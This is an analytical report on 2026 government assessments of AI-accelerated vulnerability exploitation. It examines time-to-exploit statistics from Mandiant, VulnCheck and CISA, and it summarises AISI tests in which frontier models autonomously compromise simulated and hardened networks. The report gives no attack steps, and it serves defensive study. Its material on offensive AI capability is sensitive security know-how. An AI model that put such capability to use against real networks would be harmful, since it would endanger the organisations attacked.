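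Eight weeks later, the agency had dropped the hedging. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), dated 18 June, tells network defenders that AI reduces the time between discovery and exploitation of newly published vulnerabilities, and that organisations should therefore assume attackers will get in. It cites no evidence for the change, which may reflect only the improvement in models over those eight weeks.

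### From days to hours

Other agencies put rough numbers on the acceleration, but they were measuring different things.

| Agency and month in 2026 | What gets shorter | From | To | Qualifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, April | Finding a flaw and writing an exploit | Months | Hours | "Reportedly" |
| Canada, June | The time defenders have to respond | Days or weeks | Hours | "In some cases" |
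| Australia, August | Discovery and exploitation | Days | Hours | "Has the potential to" |
| Canada, November | Reconnaissance and exploitation | Days or weeks | Minutes | "Can" |

The first figure comes from CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Australian figure comes from guidance for boards that ASD wrote with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. None of the four figures is a time to exploit in the usual sense. A model might cut the time needed to write an exploit from a month to an hour, but an attacker who learns of the flaw a week after disclosure will still start a week late. The Canadian figure for June is the closest to a patch window, but it covers responding to an attack, which can also include detecting an intruder and disconnecting a server.

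The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) published that figure two days after the joint statement but gave no example. The centre's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), published on 25 October, describes a possible example. Storm-0940, a Chinese hacking group, used an AI framework called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations and in some cases went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to cloud systems in less than three hours.

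The three-hour figure is alarming for anyone who has to catch an intruder, but it doesn't measure how fast attackers exploit new flaws. ARTEX helped the group identify targets, test passwords and explore the systems it had entered. An attacker who guesses a password doesn't need a software vulnerability, so the attack can work even if the victim installed every patch on the day it came out. The Canadian analysts said that the attackers used old techniques but linked them automatically, which was new. People still chose the targets and oversaw the operation.

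Canada's formal probability judgements do not cover speed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's current National Cyber Threat Assessment, for 2025–2026, puts AI first among five trends. The central judgement, which the agency repeated in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), is that AI is "almost certainly" lowering barriers to entry and improving the quality, scale and precision of attacks. The October bulletin applies "likely" to attacks becoming more targeted and harder to detect. The claims about hours and minutes have no probability term attached.

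Scott Jones, who heads the centre's parent agency, gave a less alarming view than these documents. He told a conference on 2 December that AI makes both attack and defence easier, and that "we are not doomed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *We are not doomed*). But he expected disruption to digital services to become a regular part of life.

### The cautious assessments

American intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment that looks mainly at the next year. AI doesn't appear in the cyber chapter of the March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), and the technology chapter has only a remark that AI could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. The analysts wrote that ransomware groups were shifting to "faster, high-volume attacks", but they didn't attribute the shift to AI.

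Gabbard (2026), presenting the assessment to the Senate as Director of National Intelligence, went further and said that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", making both attackers and defenders faster. Her one example was an extortion campaign in August 2025 that used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The campaign shows that criminals were using AI in real operations, but she didn't say whether they had exploited a new vulnerability, so it has little bearing on the patch window.

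Montgomery and Yang (2026), two analysts at a Washington think tank, criticised the assessment in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* for underestimating cyber threats and hedging on specific operations already under way. They approved of its treatment of AI as a force multiplier, so their complaint isn't really about AI timelines.

The French cyber agency, ANSSI, made the most detailed case for caution. In *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, published on 4 February 2026, it reported that it knew of no AI-enabled cyberattack on a French target and had found no AI system able to carry out every stage of an attack alone. It presumably did not count the malicious websites, apparently AI-generated, that its investigators had come across. It also knew of no confirmed case of attackers exploiting a zero-day discovered by a generative model, and it judged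 most available models too unstable and too limited to find such flaws quickly or in quantity. In one set of tests it cited, researchers tried about fifty models and got a working exploit from only three, after many hours.

ANSSI's case is strongest on zero-days, but the patch window concerns n-days, which are flaws that are already public. Its zero-day passage cites an April 2025 blog post whose author used AI to write an exploit for a published flaw before any public exploit existed. Using AI in this way would shorten the time to exploit. This is a single case, from a researcher rather than an attacker, but it shows that ANSSI could be right about zero-days even while n-day attacks were getting faster. ANSSI did accept that generative AI lets attackers act more quickly and therefore on a larger scale.

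France's ANSSI was arguably less cautious about automation than Britain's NCSC. ANSSI thought it "plausible" that skilled attackers would automate an attack completely or almost completely in the short or medium term, while NCSC considered full automation of advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. The two views may not conflict, because ANSSI gave no percentage and almost complete automation is easier to achieve than full automation.

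The agency's annual review of 2025 is similarly restrained. ANSSI noted that attackers who use social engineering had shown interest in more advanced AI tools, but that this did not yet amount to "a complete paradigm shift". The English edition, *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), came out on 19 May, when Australia was already telling organisations to patch every day. Because the review covers the previous year, it is less of a reply to the spring's warnings than its publication date suggests.

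### Germany's falling average

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published its annual report on 19 November 2026 and raised its description of the national situation from "tense" to "tense to critical", according to its *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026). BSI also gave figures for time to exploit, which the Five Eyes agencies had not done in their joint statement.

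Presse Augsburg's *BSI-Bericht* reports that the average time from a vulnerability becoming known to its first known exploitation fell from 53 days in the previous reporting period to 25 in the current one, and was eight days in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter is the last in the current period, which runs from July 2025 to June 2026 according to BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026). If each quarter had a similar number of exploited vulnerabilities, the first three averaged about 31 days. Roughly half of the fall from 53 days to eight would then have happened before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Earlier AI models may have contributed to that half, but the new generation can't explain it.

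The eight-day figure may also be too low, because attackers sometimes take many months to exploit a flaw. A vulnerability disclosed in June and first exploited in December can't appear in a report published in November. If BSI grouped vulnerabilities by the date they became known, the average for the latest quarter will rise as late cases come in. Grouping them by the date of exploitation would avoid this problem, but it is unclear from the press coverage which date BSI used.

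The German figures also seem to conflict with the British claim of May 2025 that the interval had "shrunk to days", since BSI's average for mid-2024 to mid-2025 was more than seven weeks. Both could be right, because a few vulnerabilities that go unused for a year raise an average a lot, and NCSC may have meant the typical case. But an organisation would plan its patching very differently depending on which figure it used.

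BSI forecasts that advanced AI models will probably continue the trend, but gives no end date or target figure, according to Presse Augsburg. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, went further at the launch. According to ZDFheute's *BSI sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI*, he compared an average of 61 days in 2024 with eight days in spring 2026, said the figure was probably even lower by now, and mentioned cases in which it had fallen to a few hours. A subheading in the same article says BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, expects autonomous AI attacks, but the text below it reports only her prediction that the situation will get worse.

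The BSI report describes AI as doing more than speeding up exploitation. Krone's *IT-Sicherheitslage ist „angespannt bis kritisch“* summarises the report as saying that AI finds flaws automatically, develops malicious code at the same time and links vulnerabilities into new attack paths. The number of newly known flaws rose by 35% to 160 a day, and attacks on such flaws rose by 48%. German administrators therefore had to patch more flaws in less time.

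ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, also warned in July that frontier models compress the whole process from discovery to exploitation. Its one dated forecast, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026), is that open-weight models may reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, or between April and July 2027. That is a longer lag than ASD suggested when it warned against assuming one of many months. However, ASD was writing about techniques for finding flaws, and a cheap model could copy those well before it matched a frontier model overall.

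CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, used the strongest language, writing in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) that AI-powered tools work at a pace that "fundamentally breaks the traditional patch cycle". To support this, it cited Google's estimate that the mean time to exploit had dropped to minus seven days. More zero-days alone could push the mean below zero, so the estimate doesn't establish CERT-EU's claim. It also differs from BSI's eight days by more than two weeks, which suggests that Google and BSI counted different vulnerabilities or treated zero-days differently.

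### Where the agencies part

| Agency | Horizon | Probability language | Evidence cited | Known methods or new ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five Eyes | "Months" | None | None | Faster, more complex attacks; no new method named |
| Australia | None | None | AISI, Mozilla, Anthropic | Known methods, faster |
| New Zealand | None | "Likely", but not for speed | Anthropic, in April only | Faster discovery and exploitation |
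| Canada | 2025–2026 for the main assessment | "Almost certainly", "likely", but not for speed | Microsoft on Storm-0940; its own tracking of AI tools | Known methods, newly linked |
| United States | About one year | "Likely", in Gabbard's statement | One extortion campaign | Greater speed and effectiveness |
| France | "Short or medium term" for automation | "Plausible" | Company reports, its own investigations, NCSC | Mostly known methods |
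| Germany | None reported | "Probably" | Average times to exploit | Known steps, linked into new attack paths |
| EU bodies | 9 to 12 months for open-weight models | "May" | Google, AISI | The existing attack process, compressed |

The agencies agree most on the last column. None of them forecasts a wholly new kind of attack, and even Germany's "new attack paths" combine individual flaws. This is why the alarmed agencies recommend the same measures as the cautious ones, mainly prompt patching, fewer systems exposed to the internet and stronger logins. ASD described its advice in July as largely unchanged.

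Much of the disagreement about urgency reflects when the documents were written. ANSSI published its analysis in February, and the American analysts used information up to 14 March. Both had finished before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, while every alarmed document here came out in April or later. Two of the American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, signed the Five Eyes statement three months after the cautious assessment. ANSSI had itself called for regular reassessment because attackers' habits were changing so fast. Its February findings are not evidence against later warnings about models that weren't public when it wrote.

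The rest of the gap reflects what each side treats as evidence. ANSSI started from observed attacks and found few in which AI mattered much. But it admitted that attackers' progress is hard to judge from their attacks, since an exploit written with AI may look like any other. ASD started from what models could do in tests, which gives earlier warning but is weaker evidence about defended networks. The Five Eyes agencies were trying to get executives to act, and probabilities are less useful for that than for an intelligence assessment.

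The agencies' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share sources. ANSSI cites both of the earlier NCSC assessments. Australia and the European Commission (2026) both relied on AISI's tests. The Commission cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles within months. Its other sources were CERT-EU's post, which relies on Google, and the ENISA annual report by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*. Australia and New Zealand both started from Anthropic's account of its own model. A serious flaw in AISI's tests or Anthropic's report would therefore weaken several of these warnings at once.

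## Records of how quickly vulnerabilities are exploited

NCSC wrote in May 2025 that time to exploit had "shrunk to days". The best-known public figure at the time was an average of five days, which Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had published in October 2024. CERT-EU's minus seven days is a later figure from the same series. Mandiant's average has fallen in every edition since 2018, but most of that fall came before AI models could write working exploits, and part of it reflects a growing share of zero-days rather than faster attacks on patched software.

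### Mandiant's average

Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack for each vulnerability in its sample, then takes the mean. Zero-days count as negative times. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* reports the averages up to 2022, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the latest.

| Period | Exploited vulnerabilities | Share that were zero-days | Average time to exploit |
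| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–2019 | 60 | 58% | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | – | 61% | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 246 | 62% | 32 days |
| 2023 | 138 | 70% | 5 days |
| 2024 | – | – | −1 day |
| 2025 | 127 | about 71% | −7 days (estimate) |

The 60 vulnerabilities for 2018–2019 come from *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), which stops at September 2019. The share for 2025 is approximate because it combines two Google counts. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports 127 exploited vulnerabilities in total, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days.

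In 2023, attackers exploited 97 of the 138 vulnerabilities before a patch existed. The other 41 were n-days, which were exploited only after a patch was released. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, attackers were most likely to exploit these within a month of the patch, and they exploited nearly all of them within six months. The five-day average counts exploitation before a patch as negative days, which cancel most of the positive ones, so it doesn't show how long defenders typically had to patch.

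The sign of the average time to exploit is just as easy to misread. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, took an average of −7 days to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That is true, but it was already true in 2018–2019, when the average was 63 days and most of the exploited vulnerabilities were zero-days.

Slow patching also lowers the average time to exploit. If attackers are already using a flaw, each extra day before the patch makes that flaw's time to exploit more negative. Seven of the vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022 still had no patch, and Mandiant stopped counting days for them at the end of the year. Duo reports that without this cutoff the average would have been 20 days instead of 32. Seven of the 246 vulnerabilities could therefore change the average by 12 days even if no attacker had become faster.

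### An example with five vulnerabilities

Suppose attackers exploit five vulnerabilities in one year and five very similar ones the next. The table gives the days from patch to first attack.

| Vulnerability | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −10 | −10 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 12 | 12 |
| E | 60 | −60 |
| **Mean of all five** | **16** | **−8** |
| **Median of the n-days** | **11** | **10** |

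Only E differs between the two years. In year 1, attackers first exploited it two months after the patch. In year 2, they discovered it themselves and began exploiting it two months before the vendor fixed it. This lowers the mean by 24 days and makes it negative, although attackers took as long to exploit B, C and D as before. The n-day median changes by one day, and only because E is no longer an n-day. An administrator who always patches within a week would have been safe from B, C and D in both years. If the vendor had taken 120 days to fix E, the mean would have been −20.

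Mandiant's researchers suspected a similar effect in their data for 2021 and 2022. The average time to exploitation fell from 44 days to 32, but they wrote that zero-days had skewed the average and that n-day timelines "may have grown slightly". Attackers took two months to exploit 44% of n-days, whereas in the previous period they had exploited 41% within weeks of disclosure. The zero-day share hardly changed between the two periods, so a larger share can't explain the fall in the average. Either vendors took longer to patch the zero-days, or fewer of the newly exploited flaws were very old.

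### VulnCheck's share

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, avoids this distortion by reporting a share instead of a mean. It compares the date a vulnerability's CVE record appears (CVE is the standard numbering system for publicly known vulnerabilities) with the date of the earliest evidence of exploitation. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 vulnerabilities for which such evidence first emerged in 2025. Attackers exploited 29% of them on or before the day the CVE record appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024.

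The apparent acceleration didn't last. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), written for the same company, reported that the share fell back to 23.4% of 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. However, the median time from CVE record to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

Garrity's third figure helps explain why those two results seem to conflict. He grouped vulnerabilities by the half-year in which their records appeared and found that attackers exploited about 200 of the newest group within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Exploitation in the first month was flat, so the lower median probably comes from the slower cases, for example because fewer flaws that were already years old entered the list.

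The CVE date is a convenient but inexact starting point for measuring time to exploitation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity said the reality is more complex and mentioned flaws that vendors disclose in public advisories. If an advisory comes out on Monday, an attacker uses it on Tuesday and the CVE record appears on Wednesday, VulnCheck's method counts the attack as happening before disclosure. The 23.4% can therefore include flaws that were already public, so it is not a count of zero-days.

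### CISA's list

The time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities varies widely depending on the entries counted. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, found a median of 242 days across 1,732 entries. CISA had listed 13% of them by the day of publication, while 45% took more than a year. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, which covers severe and newly disclosed vulnerabilities, gives a median of five days for 2025, down from 8.5 in 2024. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5 over the same period.

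Heaton, a technology consultant, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and concluded that the typical exploited flaw had been public for about eight months first. His data don't show that attackers are slow, because CISA can list a flaw long after the first attack. CISA only started the list in November 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 has a gap of more than five years even if attackers used it that same day. Newer entries lag too. CISA listed PHP2Shell ten days after the first attempt to exploit it on Amazon's decoys.

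Rapid7's figures have the opposite problem. Like BSI's latest average, they may be too low because the slowest cases haven't happened yet.

CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is much better evidence of which flaws attackers use than of when they started using them. An administrator can safely treat a listed flaw as urgent, but a flaw's absence from the list is weaker evidence that attackers aren't using it. Of 61 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited on VulnCheck's decoy servers in the first half of 2026, CISA had listed only 12.

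Rapid7 also tracks exploitation itself. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation started an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of it started within a week. That average may well be a median, because if it were a mean and 29% of cases took at least eight days, the rest would have to average less than one day.

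Companies that watch attacks on live servers find similarly short times. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited vulnerabilities from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers tried 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within the week. Like the figures from Amazon's decoys, these count attempts, some of which would have failed.

| Series | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest figure |
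| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant | Vulnerabilities exploited in 2025 | Patch release | First known exploitation | Mean of −7 days |
| VulnCheck | 495, first half of 2026 | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days |
| CISA's list, by Heaton | 1,732 entries | CVE publication | Addition to the list | Median of 242 days |
| CISA's list, by Rapid7 | Severe, newly disclosed in 2025 | CVE publication | Addition to the list | Median of 5 days |
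| Rapid7's own tracking | 43 severe, third quarter of 2026 | Disclosure | Exploitation | "Average" of 3 days |
| CrowdSec | 332, late 2024 to mid-2026 | CVE publication | First attack on its users' servers | 36% within a day |

The spread is wide enough that Germany's BSI could report eight days in the same year that CERT-EU cited minus seven. NCSC's "days" is consistent with some of these series but not others.

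### How breaches begin

The annual Data Breach Investigations Report from Verizon, the American telecoms company, records how attackers got in, not how quickly they did so. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that vulnerability exploitation was the most common entry point for the first time in the report's 19 years, at 31% of breaches. The year before it was 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, which also reports that the share for stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

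Some of the change may come from the way Verizon compiles its data. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes that the sample grew from 12,195 confirmed breaches to more than 22,000, and the larger sample may contain different kinds of victim. Verizon also moved pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to trick someone, out of the credentials category. TechTarget puts pretexting at 6%. Adding it back would bring credentials to 19%, still well below exploitation. Exploits have led for longer in the cases Mandiant investigates, where they have been the most common way in for six years running, with 32% in 2025.

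Faster exploitation is only one possible reason for the 31% share. The share would also rise if attackers had more flaws to choose from, passwords became harder to steal, or organisations fell behind on patching. Verizon suggested faster exploitation in its press release, which says that AI is shrinking the window for defence "from months to mere hours". But its researchers thought that falling behind on patching mattered more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The company also acknowledges that its data predate the latest frontier models.

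### What the records leave out

The time-to-exploit figures all cover only vulnerabilities that attackers used, which are a tiny minority. Google observed exploitation of only one in 431 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Most new flaws are never attacked, so an average of three days doesn't mean that a new flaw will be attacked in three days. Even among the 2023 vulnerabilities that had both a public exploit and media coverage, Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72%.

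Counting only exploited vulnerabilities can also produce a false trend. If attackers lost interest in difficult flaws that take months to exploit, those flaws would drop out of the sample and the average time to exploitation would fall, even if no attacker worked any faster.

When exploitation is first seen depends heavily on who is looking. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 and gave CISA's total as 82. VulnCheck's list draws on many outside sources, which change over time. CrowdSec was added in 2025 and was the first to report 64 of the 495. Adding its network of half a million servers will tend to make first sightings earlier, and may have contributed to the jump in VulnCheck's share in 2025.

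Investigators often discover the earliest attacks only in retrospect. In September 2025, criminals emailed executives to say they had stolen data from their companies' Oracle business software. Google then traced exploitation back to 9 August, weeks before the patch, and found suspicious activity from 10 July. Without the emails, the recorded time to exploit might have been much longer. Mandiant also has to estimate some dates because many reports give only a month or a quarter for the first attack (CPO Magazine, *Mandiant*). These errors mostly make attackers look slower than they are, so better detection alone will make the recorded time to exploit fall.

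The growing number of disclosures also changes the mix of vulnerabilities in these records. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* counted 48,196 CVE records in 2025, and Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counted 57,883 in the first eight months of 2026. Part of the growth comes from a rule change that lets more organisations issue CVE numbers. Garrity links much of the increase in exploited vulnerabilities since 2024 to three security companies that began issuing CVE numbers for WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale. Website management software, including those plugins, now makes up a third of new entries on VulnCheck's list.

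Researchers who use AI also change the mix of vulnerabilities. Google found that half of the vulnerabilities probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. After an AI agent found such a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more did so within a week. AI could therefore lower the average time to exploit by helping researchers find more of the flaws attackers want, even if no attacker used AI. So far the effect looks small, because attackers have exploited only 14 of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities that Garrity tracked (1.3%), about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general.

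### Most of the fall came before capable AI

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–2019 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by the end of 2023. In January 2024, NCSC still expected AI to give only limited help with exploit development. Models that could write exploits therefore did not cause most of the drop.

Attackers didn't need AI to exploit vulnerabilities quickly. Metrick and colleagues recorded two vulnerabilities from 2018 that attackers exploited within hours of the patch. They also listed nine from 2018 and 2019 that attackers seem to have begun exploiting within two days of someone publishing exploit code. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited half of the vulnerabilities in its 2022 sample within a week of disclosure, a larger share than in 2021.

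The shift towards zero-days also began before capable AI. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes the Five Eyes agencies' finding that attackers first used most of 2023's top exploited vulnerabilities as zero-days, up from less than half in 2022. Google's annual count of zero-days has been fairly stable, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

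Faster exploitation has plausible causes besides AI. Charrier and colleagues describe Chinese espionage groups that once guarded their exploits closely but now seem to share them, so that several groups attack soon after disclosure. That sharing would shorten the time to widespread exploitation even without AI. Kutscher, summarising Mandiant's investigations, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

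None of this rules out an effect from AI now. The older causes may have stopped contributing, and AI may be continuing the decline, but a further fall alone wouldn't be enough to establish that.

### What AI's effect would look like

If AI makes exploits quicker to write, the median time to exploit n-days should fall faster after 2025 than it did before, especially for flaws that used to take experts a long time to exploit. In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers quickly exploited a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a WordPress plugin, because the attack was simple enough to automate. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's FortiOS, despite immediate publicity and public exploit code, because a working attack had to get past several layers of protection. AI could save a lot of time on flaws like Fortinet's but little on ones like WooCommerce's. A narrowing gap in time to exploit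 between easy and hard flaws would therefore be good evidence that AI is speeding up attacks, and it would be difficult to explain by better detection or a larger number of disclosures.

The best evidence of a recent change is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose only from eight to 11, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). By subtraction, exploited n-days rose from two or three a month to six or seven. Google's researchers attributed the growth to rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, *Google*, 2026). They thought it "possible" that attackers were using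 AI to analyse patches and turn them into exploits.

This is the right kind of change, but the larger supply of flaws could account for much of the total. By the Cisco Talos and Zero Day Clock counts, monthly disclosures rose by about 80% between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. Exploited vulnerabilities rose by about 67%, so attackers were no more likely to exploit any given flaw. N-days rose faster than disclosures, to roughly two and a half times their 2025 rate. That faster growth needs another explanation, and AI is a reasonable candidate.

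The numbers are small, however, and Google warned that vendors' release schedules and bursts of attacker activity can sway them. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 22 zero-days in August alone. Without August, the 2026 average would be between nine and ten a month, not far above 2025. Google's figures also count exploited n-days but don't show how soon after disclosure they were exploited. Greig does describe the total as vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited within the eight months, which rules out delays longer than that.

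VulnCheck's data offer weaker evidence that AI has sped up exploitation. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication hardly changed in the first half of 2026, even though the number of CVE records grew by 45% on the previous six months. Garrity concluded that AI's impact had been "real but modest". But his data end in June, and few attackers can have had a Mythos-class model for much of that period. According to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic brought that class of ability to general users, with restrictions on cybersecurity work, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. VulnCheck's list also includes many plugin flaws, which were already exploited quickly, so AI could save attackers little time.

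Rapid7's figures, which run to September, show the fastest exploitation of all, with 71% in the first week. But Christiaan Beek, who leads the company's intelligence work, said that boards confuse the explosion in AI-driven discovery with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". He said only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. This is weak evidence that attackers aren't using AI, because it is rarely possible to tell from an exploit whether AI wrote it.

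None of these series separates n-days by how hard their exploits were to write. Without that breakdown, the rise in Google's n-day count could mean that attackers are using AI to read patches, or that they are exploiting the more serious flaws that researchers using AI now publish.

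## Tests of what AI models can do

Exploitation records show when attacks happened but rarely whether the attackers used AI. In a controlled test, evaluators know which model was used, how long it took and what it cost, but not how attackers will use it. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that models could turn many published vulnerabilities into working exploits in under an hour for a few dollars, and that the best models could take over a hardened simulated network on their own. None of these tests measured the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to an attack.

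### AISI's graded tasks

Most of the test results that agencies cite come from AISI, a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and later with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI grades each task's difficulty as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert.

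AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. At the end of April 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on its hardest tasks and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. AISI had presumably changed the tasks or the runs it counted, since Mythos had scored 73% earlier that month. The gap between the two models is too small to rank them. But OpenAI's models had improved a lot, since GPT-5.4 scored only 52.4%, according to gentic.news.

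One of these tasks involved reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use this skill to find out what a vendor fixed by comparing a patched program with the old version, so the task is especially relevant to time to exploit. GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours. This is only one task, and AISI may have singled it out because the result was so striking.

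### The 32-step network

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from its first foothold to the final target. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step company network that ASD cited in April. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology. AISI deliberately left a route to the target in each range.

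| Model | Completed runs, The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Completed runs, Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos come from AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI had first reported two successes for GPT-5.5 rather than three. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from such differences, and even Mythos's rise from three successes to six could be chance. Completing Cooling Tower is more informative because no model had done it before.

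Cooling Tower also gives some support to Richard Horne's June judgement about legacy technology in critical infrastructure, because AISI had by then seen a model complete a simulated attack on an industrial network. But the network was undefended, and the test didn't focus on known flaws in old equipment.

AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit.

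### How quickly the tasks get longer

To measure the pace of progress, AISI estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time. On that curve, a horizon of *H* that doubles every *D* months reaches *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months.

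In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a 2.8-fold increase over a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or a 5.9-fold increase. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and warned against treating the curve as a prediction.

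The February estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. AISI also found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, in data on software tasks from the research non-profit METR. That agreement is reassuring because METR's tasks are different, but both estimates rely on uncertain figures for how long humans take to complete the tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the others.

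AISI's tasks are also too easy to show how much the newest models can do. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. AISI later found that raising such limits also changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

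A model's time horizon measures how hard a task it can manage, expressed as the time a human would need. The model's own working time can be much shorter or longer, so a longer horizon doesn't mean a faster attack. GPT-5.5, for example, took ten minutes to do a task rated at 12 hours for a human. The doubling within months that the European Commission cites is therefore evidence that models can attempt more of an attack unaided. The time to exploit wouldn't halve each time the horizon doubled.

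### Zero Energy

AISI next spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a network without a planted weakness. It imitates the systems of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the network's protections, which include security software on the machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

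Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the cyber range. Two did so the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

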